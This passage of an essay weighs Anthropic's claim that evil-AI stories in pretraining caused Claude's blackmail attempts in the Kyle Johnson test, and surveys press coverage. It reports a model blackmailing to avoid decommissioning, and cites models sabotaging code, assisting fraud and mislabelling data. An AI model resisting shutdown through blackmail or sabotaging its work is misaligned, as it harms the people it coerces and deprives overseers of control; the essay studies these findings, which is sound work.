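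The retraining supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The advice data also worked very well, although in those conversations the user faced the temptation and the AI only gave advice. Kutasov and colleagues also added the good stories to models that had already absorbed the bad ones. A more direct test would train two models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text without menace stories, and then run both through the Kyle Johnson email scenario.

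Even if pretraining is to blame, the text responsible might not be fiction. The internet also contains news reports about dangerous AI, forum arguments, and papers by safety researchers explaining why a machine might resist being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they did not compare the effects of these kinds of text.

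The essay *Rousseau with GPUs* proposes a different cause. Novelists saw that a machine with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and the model may have reached the same conclusion from its situation. This fits an Anthropic transcript in which a model assigned the goal of serving American interests reasoned that being decommissioned "would permanently end" its ability to do so, and chose blackmail. But a fictional machine like HAL could have reasoned the same way, so a transcript cannot show whether the model worked the argument out or picked it up from a story.

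Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good character, since Anthropic had trained it on situations closely resembling the test. Opus 4.5 and later models did not have that training, so their scores are stronger evidence. But blackmail is only one kind of misconduct, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling data. Science fiction villains aren't known for mislabelling data, so evil-AI stories are a less obvious explanation for it.

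### Blaming the writers

Anthropic announced its view on X with some caution, writing "We believe the original source of the behaviour was internet text" portraying AI as evil. Leistner (2026) reported the statement for Euronews in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*. Within days, some retellings had dropped the "we believe". The headline of Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026) went on to give science fiction as "the reason". The Next Web also pointed to Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL, and concluded that Claude had blackmailed Kyle "because we wrote the script".

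The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) had some basis, because the technical report does single out science fiction. But a reader who saw only the headlines would miss the company's admission that its own safety training had a gap. Anthropic itself chose to train Claude almost entirely on conversations and then give it an email account.

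This is the best answer to the charge that Anthropic was shifting blame to writers. The company also acknowledged the gap on X, adding that its post-training at the time made the behaviour neither worse nor better. But Leistner quoted only the sentence about internet text, which on its own sounds like blaming writers. In *Anthropic's AI Psychosis Is Covering Up a Gambling Problem*, Bryson (2026) accuses Anthropic more broadly of trying to create something that is "theirs but not their responsibility" by treating its models as deserving moral consideration. A company that blamed its model's conduct on old films would give her another example, though she was not writing about the blackmail tests.

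*Rousseau with GPUs* also raises the objection that if Claude simply absorbs whatever it reads, it absorbed the constitution the same way, and Anthropic has only replaced one story with another. That may be true, but Kyle Johnson mainly needs the model not to send the email, so the objection matters less to him than to a philosopher.

In April, a month before Anthropic's announcement, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argued that such tales reveal more about people than about language models. If Anthropic is right, that distinction is weakening, because the tales now help shape how the models behave. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, accepts this explanation and considers how to improve the stories that models learn from.

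It would be a mistake to turn that into a policy for novelists, because developers choose their training data and can filter out stories or add new ones. Anthropic, for example, had an AI write 12,000 stories about well-behaved AIs.
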